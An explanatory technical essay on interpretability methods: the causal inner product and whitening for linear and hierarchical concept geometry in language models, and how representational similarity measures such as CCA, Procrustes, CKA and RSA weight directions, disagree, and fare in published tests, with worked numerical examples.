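Checking every pair of concepts would be impossible, so they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a random word is French, for example, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They then use the inverse of the unembedding vectors' covariance matrix as *G*, which is equivalent to whitening the vectors and taking ordinary dot products.

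For example, if "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1), the gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1). Their ordinary cosine is 0.71. The covariance matrix has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). With this inverse as *G*, the inner product of the two directions is 0, and whitening turns the parallelogram formed by the four words into a square.

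This inner product has the advantage that it doesn't change if we apply an invertible map to all the unembedding vectors, but it depends on the vocabulary. If we add a fifth word at the same point as "roi", the cosine between the two directions becomes 0.17, because gender and language are now correlated. A real vocabulary contains word fragments, punctuation and several forms of the same word, and each of these has equal weight in the covariance.

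The principle also leaves some freedom in choosing the inner product. With *d* coordinates, an inner product has *d*(*d* + 1)/2 free numbers, and making *d* separable concepts perpendicular fixes all but *d* of them. The remaining numbers set the relative lengths of the concepts' directions. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, so they take the simplest option. Separable concepts stay perpendicular under any choice, but the cosines between other concepts can change.

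Under the inner product, most pairs of the 27 concepts tested in LLaMA-2 were nearly perpendicular. The exceptions were mainly pairs of related concepts, such as different verb forms or different pairs of languages. In a steering test, adding the gender vector to the final activation made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not affect the choice between "King" and "king".

This test is less independent than it looks, because adding a vector *v* to *h* changes the relative score of two words by exactly *v*ᵀ(γ(*y*₁) − γ(*y*₀)), whatever the text. When *v* comes from the causal inner product, this is the same inner product computed again. The test still shows that the near-zero values have a practical meaning at the last layer, because they predict which word choices a steering vector hardly affects.

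### What did whitening seem to show about hierarchies?

Some concepts, such as being an animal, have no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the method to these concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. For each category, they looked for a direction in the whitened space on which the category's words have similar, high values and other words have values near zero. They then gave each direction a length so that they could add and subtract category vectors.

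Moving an activation towards "animal" shouldn't change whether a mammal is more likely than a bird. This led Park and colleagues to two predictions:

- **Hierarchies are perpendicular.** The vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and to the difference between "bird" and "mammal".
- **Categories form simplices.** The vectors for three alternatives should form a triangle, those for four a tetrahedron, and so on. These shapes are called simplices.

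They tested the predictions on Gemma-2B, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each category had at least 50 words. The cosine between a parent category and the difference between child and parent was close to zero, as predicted, but not when they centred the vectors without whitening them. Adding the plant-to-animal direction changed the relative scores of plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, but those of mammal and reptile words by only −0.06.

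*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) offers some further support for whitening. It reports that an SAE trained on unwhitened unembedding vectors learned no meaningful features. The researchers judged this by reading example words, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

### Do random categories give the same geometry?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that whitening in a high-dimensional space produces these results for almost any categories. They ran the original code on three kinds of data where they didn't expect the geometry to appear:

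- **Emotions.** Words for joy were spread around zero on the sadness axis, although joy and sadness are opposites.
- **Nonsense categories.** They made five groups of unrelated words, one of which began with toaster, penguin, jelly and cactus. These groups showed the same orthogonality and formed simplices.
- **Random vectors.** Replacing the trained unembedding vectors with random ones gave the same geometry.

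The emotion result is the weakest of the three. Park and colleagues define the sadness axis as separating sad words from all others, so any word that isn't sad should be near zero. The method therefore can't distinguish the opposite of sadness from something unrelated to it. Golechha and colleagues object that steering away from sadness would then not lead to joy.

They explain the other results by starting with a vocabulary that has no more words than the space has dimensions. Whitening can then make every word perpendicular to every other, whatever the network learned. Kornblith and colleagues' theorem about scores that are unchanged by all invertible maps rests on the same fact. Any invented hierarchy will then pass the test. Suppose the vocabulary is the letters *a* to *f*, each on its own axis. Call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs", and call *a* a "lant", a kind of blegg. The blegg vector is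 the average of its members, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0), and the lant vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their difference is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with the blegg vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0.

Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In *d* dimensions, their cosines average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B, or about 1.3 degrees from a right angle.

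This figure holds only when the variance is equal in every direction, as it is after whitening. If the variances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the typical cosine between random vectors is about √(Σλᵢ²)/Σλᵢ. If ten of the 2,048 directions have variance 100 and the rest have variance 1, the typical cosine is about 0.11, and whitening reduces it to 0.022. So a smaller cosine after whitening doesn't by itself show that two concepts are separate.

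Any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle, which is a simplex, and in thousands of dimensions a handful of points will almost never line up. Finding that category vectors form a simplex is therefore very weak evidence about meaning.

### Do the added controls answer the objection?

Among the controls Park and colleagues added in the published version of their paper, one replaced each category's parent with a random category. This moved the cosines far from zero, so near-orthogonality between random vectors isn't enough to produce the result. If a child vector *c* and a parent vector *p* are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between *p* and *c* − *p* is −0.71. The cosine is zero only when *c*ᵀ*p* equals *p*ᵀ*p*. But this control doesn't address the blegg example, in which the parent's words include the child's.

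The other controls do address it. Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which destroys their meaning but keeps the word lists nested. They also repeated the analysis using a random 70% of each category's words, chosen separately for parent and child so that the lists were no longer properly nested.

| Unembedding vectors | All words | Separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
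| Original | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Shuffled | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

The middle column confirms the critics' main point: meaningless categories pass the original test if one list contains the other. Park and colleagues derive this result much as the blegg example does. But in the last column, the original vectors pass and the shuffled ones fail, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that the orthogonality reflects meaning.

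Sampling noise accounts for the shuffled result. It adds to the length of a parent vector, and the child vector shares only part of it, so the difference between child and parent points slightly away from the parent. For averages of random vectors, the expected cosine between this difference and the parent is about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.16 if it has four times as many. The original vectors probably avoid this effect because words in a real category have a strong component in common, so sampling noise matters less. The control therefore shows that the trained model groups related words together, but it is weaker evidence that the model represents each level of a hierarchy in its own perpendicular direction.

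Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer an explanation that fits this reading. They observe that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. From this they derive that the leading principal components of the word vectors should separate broad categories first, such as animals from plants, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They found this pattern in word2vec, a simple word-embedding method, and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. They conclude that the hierarchical geometry is real, but that it can arise from word statistics without exactly perpendicular concept directions. Their theory also predicts that splits at the same level have equal eigenvalues, so PCA can return mixtures of them.

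Researchers still use the causal inner product to judge whether concepts are separate. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), for example, treats near-zero values as a sign of approximate separability between languages. But unrelated vectors also have near-zero values by default after whitening, so large values are more informative than small ones.

The method also has a narrower range than most uses of cosine similarity. It whitens the unembedding vectors, which describe only the last layer, and Park and colleagues say the geometry of internal layers remains an open question. It also needs concepts that single tokens can express. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out this limit and extends the study of hierarchies to multi-token names and intermediate layers. Sycophancy has no obvious list of single tokens that express it, so Vennemeyer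 and colleagues' cosines between flattery and agreement can't be converted to the causal inner product. Their steering test remains the better evidence that the behaviours are separate.

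## Why do similarity measures disagree about the same two representations?

Cosine similarity compares two directions, but comparing two networks usually means comparing whole representations. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists more than thirty measures for this. The same pair can score as similar on one measure and dissimilar on another, because the measures differ in which differences they ignore and how much weight they give to each direction.

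### One pair, three scores

Suppose two networks process the same four film reviews. The column *u* = (½, ½, −½, −½) records whether each review is positive, and *v* = (½, −½, ½, −½) records whether it is formal. Each column has mean 0 and length 1, and the two are perpendicular. The first network's representation is *X* = [3*u*, *v*], and the second's is *Y* = [*u*, 3*v*].

| Review | Position in *X* | Position in *Y* |
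|---|---|---|
| A, positive and formal | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| B, positive and slangy | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −1.5) |
| C, negative and formal | (−1.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| D, negative and slangy | (−1.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −1.5) |

Both networks record the sentiment and formality of every review, but the first spreads the reviews three times as far by sentiment as by formality, and the second does the reverse. CCA gives this pair a score of 1.00, Procrustes similarity 0.60, and linear CKA 0.22.

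### Measures based on canonical correlations

CCA looks for a weighted sum of *X*'s columns and a weighted sum of *Y*'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. It then finds the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller representation has no columns left. If that representation has *p* columns, the mean squared CCA correlation is

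*R*²CCA = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₚ²) / *p*

In the example, *X*'s first column is three times *Y*'s first column, so ρ₁ = 1. *X*'s second column is one third of *Y*'s second, so ρ₂ = 1 too, and the score is 1.00. Because the weights can undo any stretch, no invertible map of either representation changes the score, and every direction counts equally, however little the activations vary along it.

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) proposed removing the directions with the least variance before running CCA. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) runs PCA on each representation, keeps enough components to explain a chosen share of the variance (usually 99%), and averages the canonical correlations between the remaining components. The first principal component explains 90% of the variance in both *X* and *Y*, so a 99% threshold keeps both components and gives a similarity of 1.00, but an 85% threshold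 keeps only *u* from *X* and only *v* from *Y*, and gives 0.

Raghu and colleagues describe SVCCA as unaffected by invertible maps, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that this is true only if the map doesn't change which subspace PCA keeps. For example, multiplying *X*'s second column by 9 makes *v* the largest component, and with the 85% threshold, the score rises from 0 to 1.

Projection-weighted CCA keeps all the directions but weights them. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, introduced it after comparing layers during training with the same layers at the end. Many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had settled, so they concluded that those directions were probably noise. Their score is

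α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |*h*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ|

where *h*ᵢ is the *i*-th weighted sum that CCA found in *X*, rescaled to length 1, *x*ⱼ is *X*'s *j*-th column, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. A direction counts for more if it makes up more of *X*.

The projection-weighted score depends on which representation supplies the weights. Let *w* = (½, −½, −½, ½), a third pattern perpendicular to *u* and *v*, and let *Z* = [*u*, 3*w*]. *X* and *Z* share only *u*, so their canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and the mean squared CCA correlation is 0.50. The projection-weighted score is 0.75 with weights from *X* and 0.25 with weights from *Z*. Rotating the axes can also change the weights, because each weight is computed by summing absolute values over the columns.

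One of Morcos and colleagues' findings depended on whether CCA was weighted. They trained groups of five image networks either on correct labels or on one fixed set of random labels. Projection-weighted CCA showed the networks trained on correct labels becoming more similar to one another over the final two layers. Unweighted CCA showed the same broad differences between the groups, but not this increase.

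### Measures that favour high-variance directions

Linear regression is a simpler way to compare representations. The score is the share of *X*'s variance that a linear formula can predict from *Y*:

*R*² = 1 − min ‖*X* − *YB*‖² / ‖*X*‖²

The minimum is over all matrices *B*, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries, as before. The score is 1.00 in the example because rescaling *Y*'s columns reproduces *X*. The score weights each direction by its variance in the representation being predicted, so it also depends on which representation predicts the other. *Z* predicts 90% of *X*'s variance, but *X* predicts only 10% of *Z*'s.

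Procrustes similarity allows only a rotation. It turns *Y* to match *X* as closely as possible, then takes the cosine between the two matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers:

Procrustes similarity = (sum of the singular values of *Y*ᵀ*X*) / (‖*X*‖ ‖*Y*‖)

Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. *Y*ᵀ*X* has 3 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its singular values sum to 6. Both ‖*X*‖ and ‖*Y*‖ are √10, which makes the score 6/10. No rotation gives a higher score, and none can match the two representations exactly, because reviews A and B are 1 apart in *X* and 3 apart in *Y*, and rotations preserve distances. A quarter turn would place one rectangle of points exactly over the other, but every corner would have the wrong review.

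Linear CKA starts from a table of dot products between every pair of inputs in each representation. The score is the cosine between the two tables. Kornblith and colleagues show that, once each column has mean 0, this equals

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Review A's dot products with itself and reviews B, C and D are 2.5, 2, −2 and −2.5 in *X*, and 2.5, −2, 2 and −2.5 in *Y*. A is unlike D in both tables, but it is similar to B only in *X* and to C only in *Y*. The formula gives a similarity of 18/82, or 0.22.

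The three scores are closely related when two representations have the same principal directions, as *X* and *Y* do. List the spread along *u* and *v* in each: (3, 1) for *X* and (1, 3) for *Y*. Procrustes similarity is the cosine between these lists. CKA is the cosine between the squared lists, (9, 1) and (1, 9). CCA in effect replaces every number with 1. The scores therefore move apart as the spreads become less equal:

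| Larger spread ÷ smaller | CCA | Procrustes | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Kornblith and colleagues object to CCA partly because it doesn't distinguish between networks that share their large components and networks that share their small ones. For example, [3*u*, *w*] shares *X*'s large component, and [3*w*, *v*] shares its small one. CCA gives both a score of 0.50 against *X*, while CKA gives 0.99 and 0.01. The objection is persuasive if larger components matter more, which is often plausible, but a near-zero CKA score could also hide a small shared component that the network relies on.

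Kornblith and colleagues trained transformers to translate, and compared activations just before and just after the normalisation gains, which scale each coordinate separately. After the gains, CKA showed a checkerboard pattern because the transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. This pattern was consistent across networks, but CCA couldn't detect it because its values were identical before and after the gains.

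CKA scores can depend on the kernel, the function that measures how alike two inputs are within a representation. Linear CKA uses the dot product. A common alternative is the RBF kernel, which falls towards zero as inputs get further apart, at a rate the researcher chooses. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments. But if the RBF kernel falls too quickly, each input resembles only itself in both representations, and the score approaches 1 whichever two representations are compared.

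### Measures of distances and neighbours

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each representation and correlates the two lists. The four reviews form six pairs:

| Pairs | Distance in *X* | Distance in *Y* |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D (same sentiment) | 1 | 3 |
| A–C and B–D (same formality) | 3 | 1 |
| A–D and B–C (nothing in common) | 3.16 | 3.16 |

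The rank correlation between the lists is 0.50, and the ordinary correlation is −0.38. Ranking treats the step from 3 to 3.16 as equal to the step from 1 to 3, which gives more weight to agreement on the most distant pairs. Two studies that both report "RSA" may therefore report correlations with opposite signs.

Whether rotation affects RSA also depends on the distance it uses. Klabunde and colleagues mark standard RSA as sensitive to rotation, while Khosla and Williams list it among the measures that rotation doesn't affect. Both can be right because they mean different versions of RSA. The original version compares two inputs by correlating their coordinates, which first subtracts each input's average coordinate. A rotation changes what that subtraction removes, as it does in LayerNorm. Rotation doesn't affect versions that use Euclidean distances or cosines.

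Nearest-neighbour measures, such as the overlap that Cain reported, depend only on which inputs are close together. They compare each input's *k* nearest neighbours in the two representations. With *k* = 1 the example scores 0, because A's nearest neighbour is B in *X* and C in *Y*. With *k* = 2 it scores 1.00, because A's two nearest neighbours are B and C in both representations. The score jumps partly because the example has only four inputs, but the choice of *k* always determines how local the comparison is.

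A hybrid called CKNNA applies CKA only to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both representations. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula, which keeps only those pairs in the two tables of dot products. With *k* = 2, and leaving out each review's dot product with itself, CKNNA for *X* and *Y* is −1, the lowest possible score, even though their neighbour lists agree completely. This is because every remaining dot product has opposite signs in the two tables.

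### Measures that match single neurons

The strictest measures compare individual neurons, which are the columns of *X* and *Y*. One such measure, correlation matching, pairs the columns one to one so that their average correlation is as high as possible. Each column of *X* is a multiple of the column in the same position in *Y*, so the score is 1.00.

Rotating *Y* by 45 degrees changes its columns to (*u* + 3*v*)/√2 and (−*u* + 3*v*)/√2. The first correlates at 0.32 with *u* and 0.95 with *v*, the second at −0.32 and 0.95. Both new columns resemble *v*, but only one can be paired with it, so the best pairing averages 0.32 and 0.95, giving 0.63. CCA, Procrustes and CKA stay at 1.00, 0.60 and 0.22. Khosla and Williams used the pairing score's sensitivity to rotation in their rotation experiment on image networks, since a measure that ignores rotations couldn't have shown whether the networks'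 own axes were special.

One way to relax the matching is to match each neuron to the most similar one in the other network, even if several neurons match the same one. The score then depends on which network's neurons are matched to the other's. In the turned example, *X*'s columns average 0.63, but both of *Y*'s columns match *v* and average 0.95. Khosla and Williams also show that this method makes wide networks look similar to everything. For example, a network whose only neuron is *u* and a network whose only neuron is *v* have nothing in common, but each matches perfectly to a third network that contains both neurons.

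Their alternative, soft matching, assigns every network the same total weight. Each neuron in a network of *N* neurons has weight 1/*N*, which can be divided among several partners, as long as no partner receives more than its own weight in total. The one-neuron network's weight is now split equally between the two neurons in the third network, so it scores 0.50 instead of 1.00. When two networks have the same number of neurons, soft matching gives the same score as one-to-one matching.

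### What each measure ignores and what it weights

The table assumes that the researcher has first subtracted each column's mean, and that RSA and nearest neighbours use Euclidean distance.

| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | What it weights | *X* and *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | Any invertible map | All directions equally | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | Rotation and uniform scaling | The components it keeps, equally | 1.00 at a 99% threshold, 0 at 85% |
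| Projection-weighted CCA | Uniform scaling | Directions that make up more of one representation | 1.00 |
| Linear regression | Any invertible map of the predictor; rotation and uniform scaling of the target | High-variance directions of the target | 1.00 |
| Procrustes | Rotation and uniform scaling | High-variance directions, by standard deviation | 0.60 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling | High-variance directions, by variance | 0.22 |
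| RSA with rank correlation | Rotation and uniform scaling | The order of all the distances | 0.50 |
| Nearest neighbours | Rotation and uniform scaling | Local neighbourhoods | 0 for *k* = 1, 1.00 for *k* = 2 |
| Matching by correlation | Reordering and positive rescaling of neurons | Single neurons | 1.00, or 0.63 after the turn |

*X* and *Y* differ only in the scale of each column, so the appropriate score depends partly on where the activations come from. After a ReLU, the next layer can compensate for that difference, so a score of 1.00 is reasonable. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, the next layer can't compensate for it, so the score should be below 1.

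Knowing which changes a similarity measure ignores doesn't tell us how far other changes will lower its score. Procrustes and CKA ignore exactly the same changes, yet one gives nearly three times the score of the other. Choosing between them means deciding how much more a high-variance direction should count than a low-variance one. The architecture doesn't determine that, so researchers have to test the measures against something else, such as the networks' behaviour.

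### What goes wrong with too few inputs?

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure unaffected by invertible maps can't distinguish representations that have at least as many coordinates as inputs. To see why, let *X* and *Y* be full-rank matrices with *n* rows and *d* columns, where *d* ≥ *n*.

1. Add *d* − *n* rows to *X*, perpendicular to the existing rows and independent of each other. This gives a square, invertible matrix *X*′. Do the same to *Y* to get *Y*′.
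2. Let *A* = *X*′⁻¹*Y*′. This matrix is invertible, and *X*′*A* = *Y*′.
3. The first *n* rows of that equation are *XA* = *Y*, so a measure that ignores *A* has to give *X* and *Y* the same score.

With the four reviews, CCA gives 1.00 for any two representations that each have three independent columns with mean 0, even if the columns consist of random numbers. A column of four numbers with mean 0 has only three degrees of freedom, so any three such independent columns span the same space as *u*, *v* and *w*.

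The problem fades slowly as inputs are added. For two unrelated random representations, mean squared CCA averages about *d*/*n*, the same inflation that affects a multiple correlation with random ratings. Linear CKA is inflated too, because every input has a large dot product with itself in both tables. If the variance is equal in all directions, it comes to about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 4,096 coordinates, two unrelated representations would score:

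| Inputs | CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A CKA of 0.80 counted as high similarity in the layer-merging study described earlier, but that threshold means little without knowing the number of inputs.

CKA usually does better than this on real activations, because a few directions hold most of the variance. The *d* in the formula then becomes (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances. In the earlier example, where ten of 2,048 directions have variance 100 and the rest have variance 1, *d* is about 90, and 1,000 inputs give a CKA of only 0.08. CCA would still give 1.00, because it counts every direction equally. Klabunde and colleagues also point to a debiased version of CKA, which leaves out each input's product with itself, and stress that it is important when there are fewer inputs than coordinates.

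### Shape metrics: choosing the transformations first

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, make the choice of invariance an explicit first step:

1. Choose a set *G* of transformations that shouldn't count as differences.
2. Find the transformation *T* in *G* that brings *Y* closest to *X*.
3. Report the distance that remains, *d*(*X*, *Y*) = min ‖*X* − *YT*‖. If both representations have been scaled to length 1, the angle between them serves equally well.

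If *G* contains only permutations, this is one-to-one matching of neurons, using raw activations instead of correlations. If *G* contains all rotations, it is the Procrustes distance, and the angle between *X* and *Y* is 53 degrees, whose cosine is the same 0.60 as before.

The set *G* must be a group, meaning that it contains the reverse of each transformation and the result of applying any two in a row. Every transformation in *G* must also preserve distances. Linear regression allows transformations that don't, so its result depends on which representation is used to predict the other. The best prediction of *X* from *Z* misses by a distance of 1, while the best prediction of *Z* from *X* misses by 3.

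Invertible maps can stretch the space, so they can't be in *G*. Williams and colleagues handle them by whitening the representations and then rotating them. A setting α controls how much to whiten. Partial whitening changes the length of the column of scores on a principal component from *s* to α*s* + (1 − α).

| α | *X* becomes | *Y* becomes | Angle | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no whitening) | [3*u*, *v*] | [*u*, 3*v*] | 53° | 0.60 |
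| 0.5 | [2*u*, *v*] | [*u*, 2*v*] | 37° | 0.80 |
| 0 (full whitening) | [*u*, *v*] | [*u*, *v*] | 0° | 1.00 |

The cosine equals Procrustes similarity at one end of α's range and the mean canonical correlation at the other, so the choice of α alone explains the disagreement between 0.60 and 1.00. At intermediate values of α, the angle also depends on the units. Doubling every activation in *X* changes its spreads from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2. With α = 0.5, these become 3.5 and 1.5, whereas the ratio before doubling was 2 to 1.

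The two conditions on *G* guarantee the triangle inequality, so the distance between two models is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Aligning the first model to the third and then the third to the second is an allowed transformation, so the best direct alignment must be at least as good as this two-step one.

Clustering assumes that two models close to a third are also fairly close to each other, but this can fail when 1 minus the similarity is used as a distance, as in many studies. Suppose model M has a cosine of 0.87 with both K and L, while K and L have a cosine of 0.50 with each other. M is then 0.13 from each of the others, but K and L are 0.50 apart, almost twice the distance through M. A program that groups models close to M would put K and L together with no guarantee that they are alike. Angles are consistent as distances here, because K and L are each 30 degrees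 from M and 60 degrees from each other, which equals the distance through M.

Williams and colleagues used 1 minus the similarity as a distance and found such violations for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of image networks. RSA with rank correlation had violations for 14 of the 1,128 brain pairs. When they clustered the brain regions, the trees from the two kinds of distance were about 85% similar.

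Converting a cosine to an angle is an improvement, but a limited one. It never changes which of two pairs is closer, so it affects only methods that add or average distances. Changing the whitening can reverse the order. Without whitening, *X* is 26 degrees from [3*u*, *w*] and 53 degrees from *Y*. With full whitening, *X* is 60 degrees from [3*u*, *w*] and 0 degrees from *Y*.

The framework also lets a researcher choose *G* to suit the architecture. A layer in an image network has many channels at each position in the image. Researchers usually flatten these into one long vector, which allows rotations that mix positions, so scrambling the pixels the same way in every image does not change the score. Williams and colleagues instead allow rotations among the channels but only shifts across positions, so scrambling does change their score. For layers with a ReLU, Godfrey and colleagues built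 versions of Procrustes and CKA that ignore only reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons.

Similarity measures that allow more kinds of transformation need more inputs to give a stable result, because a flexible alignment can fit noise. In Williams and colleagues' tests on image networks, distances invariant to invertible maps needed more inputs to stabilize than those invariant only to rotations or permutations. The distance computed on flattened activations was still rising after all 10,000 test images.

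Researchers using shape metrics have to choose α and the number of dimensions *p* to which they reduce each layer before the comparison. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) uses *p* = 100 and α = 0, on the grounds that ignoring more transformations makes distances easier to interpret across layers of different shapes. Kornblith and colleagues' argument about variance supports α = 1.

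## Which similarity measures have held up in tests?

Procrustes has the most consistent record so far, CKA's record is uneven, and no measure has come first in every test. These tests apply the measures to representations that researchers already have reason to call similar or different. Some researchers judge this by how the networks behave, while others build representations that differ in a known way.

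### Do the scores follow accuracy?

Ding and colleagues also tested two other measures in the experiment where CKA failed to detect the deletion of most of BERT's principal components. The Procrustes distance exceeded the difference between two training seeds after they had deleted about 85% of the components, when accuracy had dropped from 80% to 70%. Projection-weighted CCA crossed the same threshold after they had deleted about 55%, when accuracy was still 75%.

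They then built a larger benchmark of 30,480 examples, which works as follows:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as layer depth or training seed.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy as the reference.
3. For every other representation, compute its distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy.
4. Report the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps.

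These are some of the results for language models:

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and number of deleted components | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
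| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was always close to the best measure, though it never led by much. Its average over all the language tests was 0.58, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA. On image networks, Procrustes and CKA were nearly tied, at 0.30 and 0.31. Ding and colleagues attribute the consistency of Procrustes to how it weights directions, which is less equally than CCA and less steeply than CKA.

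All three measures did badly in the last two rows. The same happened with 100 image networks that differed only in their random seeds, where the correlations with accuracy on corrupted images were 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. One likely reason is that accuracy varied less in these tests than in the third row, where it ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The scores can therefore reflect large differences in performance, but there is little evidence that they reflect small ones.

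### Do the scores follow agreement between models?

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared networks by their individual decisions, because two networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of 19 image networks, using 20 datasets that included silhouettes, faces and flowers. For every pair of networks, they measured how similar the classifiers' outputs and errors were, then checked whether pairs that behaved alike also had similar representations.

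| Measure | Correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear regression probably did badly because it is too flexible. Bo and colleagues report that a trained network's activations can predict those of an untrained network well, although the two behave very differently.

Untrained networks may also explain much of the success of Procrustes and CKA. The comparison included untrained versions of four architectures, which behave unlike any trained network. A measure that could only tell trained networks from untrained ones would therefore still correlate with behaviour. Procrustes separated the two groups very well, with a gap of 3.73 standard deviations between its scores within and across them, compared with 0.57 for CCA. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly coarse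 distinctions. Repeating the analysis on the trained networks alone would show whether Procrustes also detects finer differences in behaviour.

### Can a high score hide missing information?

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, tested similarity measures by trying to exploit them. They used recordings of monkey neurons from five experiments. In one, the monkeys watched moving coloured dots and judged either their colour or their motion. For each experiment, the researchers generated random noise of the same shape as the recordings and adjusted it by gradient descent until its similarity to the recordings was close to 1. During this optimization, they checked how accurately a classifier could read the experiment's variables from the synthetic data, such as whether the monkey was supposed to attend to colour or motion.

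In one of the moving-dot datasets, CKA and ordinary linear regression scores came close to 1 while the classifier still did worse on the synthetic data than on the real recordings. In another dataset, the score needed for the synthetic data to carry most of the information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For an angle-based version of Procrustes, that score was about 0.5 in one dataset and 0.8 in another. A threshold such as "0.8 is high similarity" therefore can't carry over from one measure or dataset to another.

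Cloos and colleagues traced CKA's weakness to the way it treats small components. Suppose we replace one principal component of a representation with unrelated noise of the same variance, and compare the result with the original. With many inputs, the scores are approximately

Procrustes similarity ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σλᵢ

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ²

where λₖ is the variance of the replaced component and the sums run over all the components. For example, suppose three components hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the variance. Replacing the smallest lowers Procrustes similarity to 0.90 but CKA only to 0.98. If that component carried the colour-or-motion instruction, a CKA of 0.98 would hide its complete loss.

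This test shows that a representation can get a high score without the relevant information, but not how often this happens. The test used gradient descent to raise the score directly, which ordinary training doesn't do. The problem also can't occur at a linear CKA of exactly 1, because the two representations then differ only by a rotation and uniform scaling. But researchers usually report high scores below 1, where it can occur.

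Procrustes was a stricter measure than CKA, at least on one dataset where Cloos and colleagues optimised the two scores together. A high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but a high CKA score could occur with a wide range of Procrustes scores.

### Can the score fall when the function stays the same?

CKA can also fall when a classifier's decisions don't change, a problem Davari and colleagues raised in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning* (2022). According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), they found that CKA responds to changes that keep classes linearly separable, such as shifting one local group of points.

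A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Take 1,000 inputs with 100 uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1, so that a typical input is about 10 units from the mean. Now move ten typical inputs by 50 units along a coordinate that the classifier ignores. The classifier's output is the same for every input, but comparing the representation before and after the move gives these scores:

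| Measure | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | 0.99 |
| Procrustes | 0.90 |
| Linear CKA | 0.36 |

The ten inputs raise the variance of that coordinate from 1 to about 26. Because CKA squares the variances, this coordinate then outweighs the other 99 combined. The squaring that makes CKA miss the loss of small components also makes it sensitive to a few outliers.

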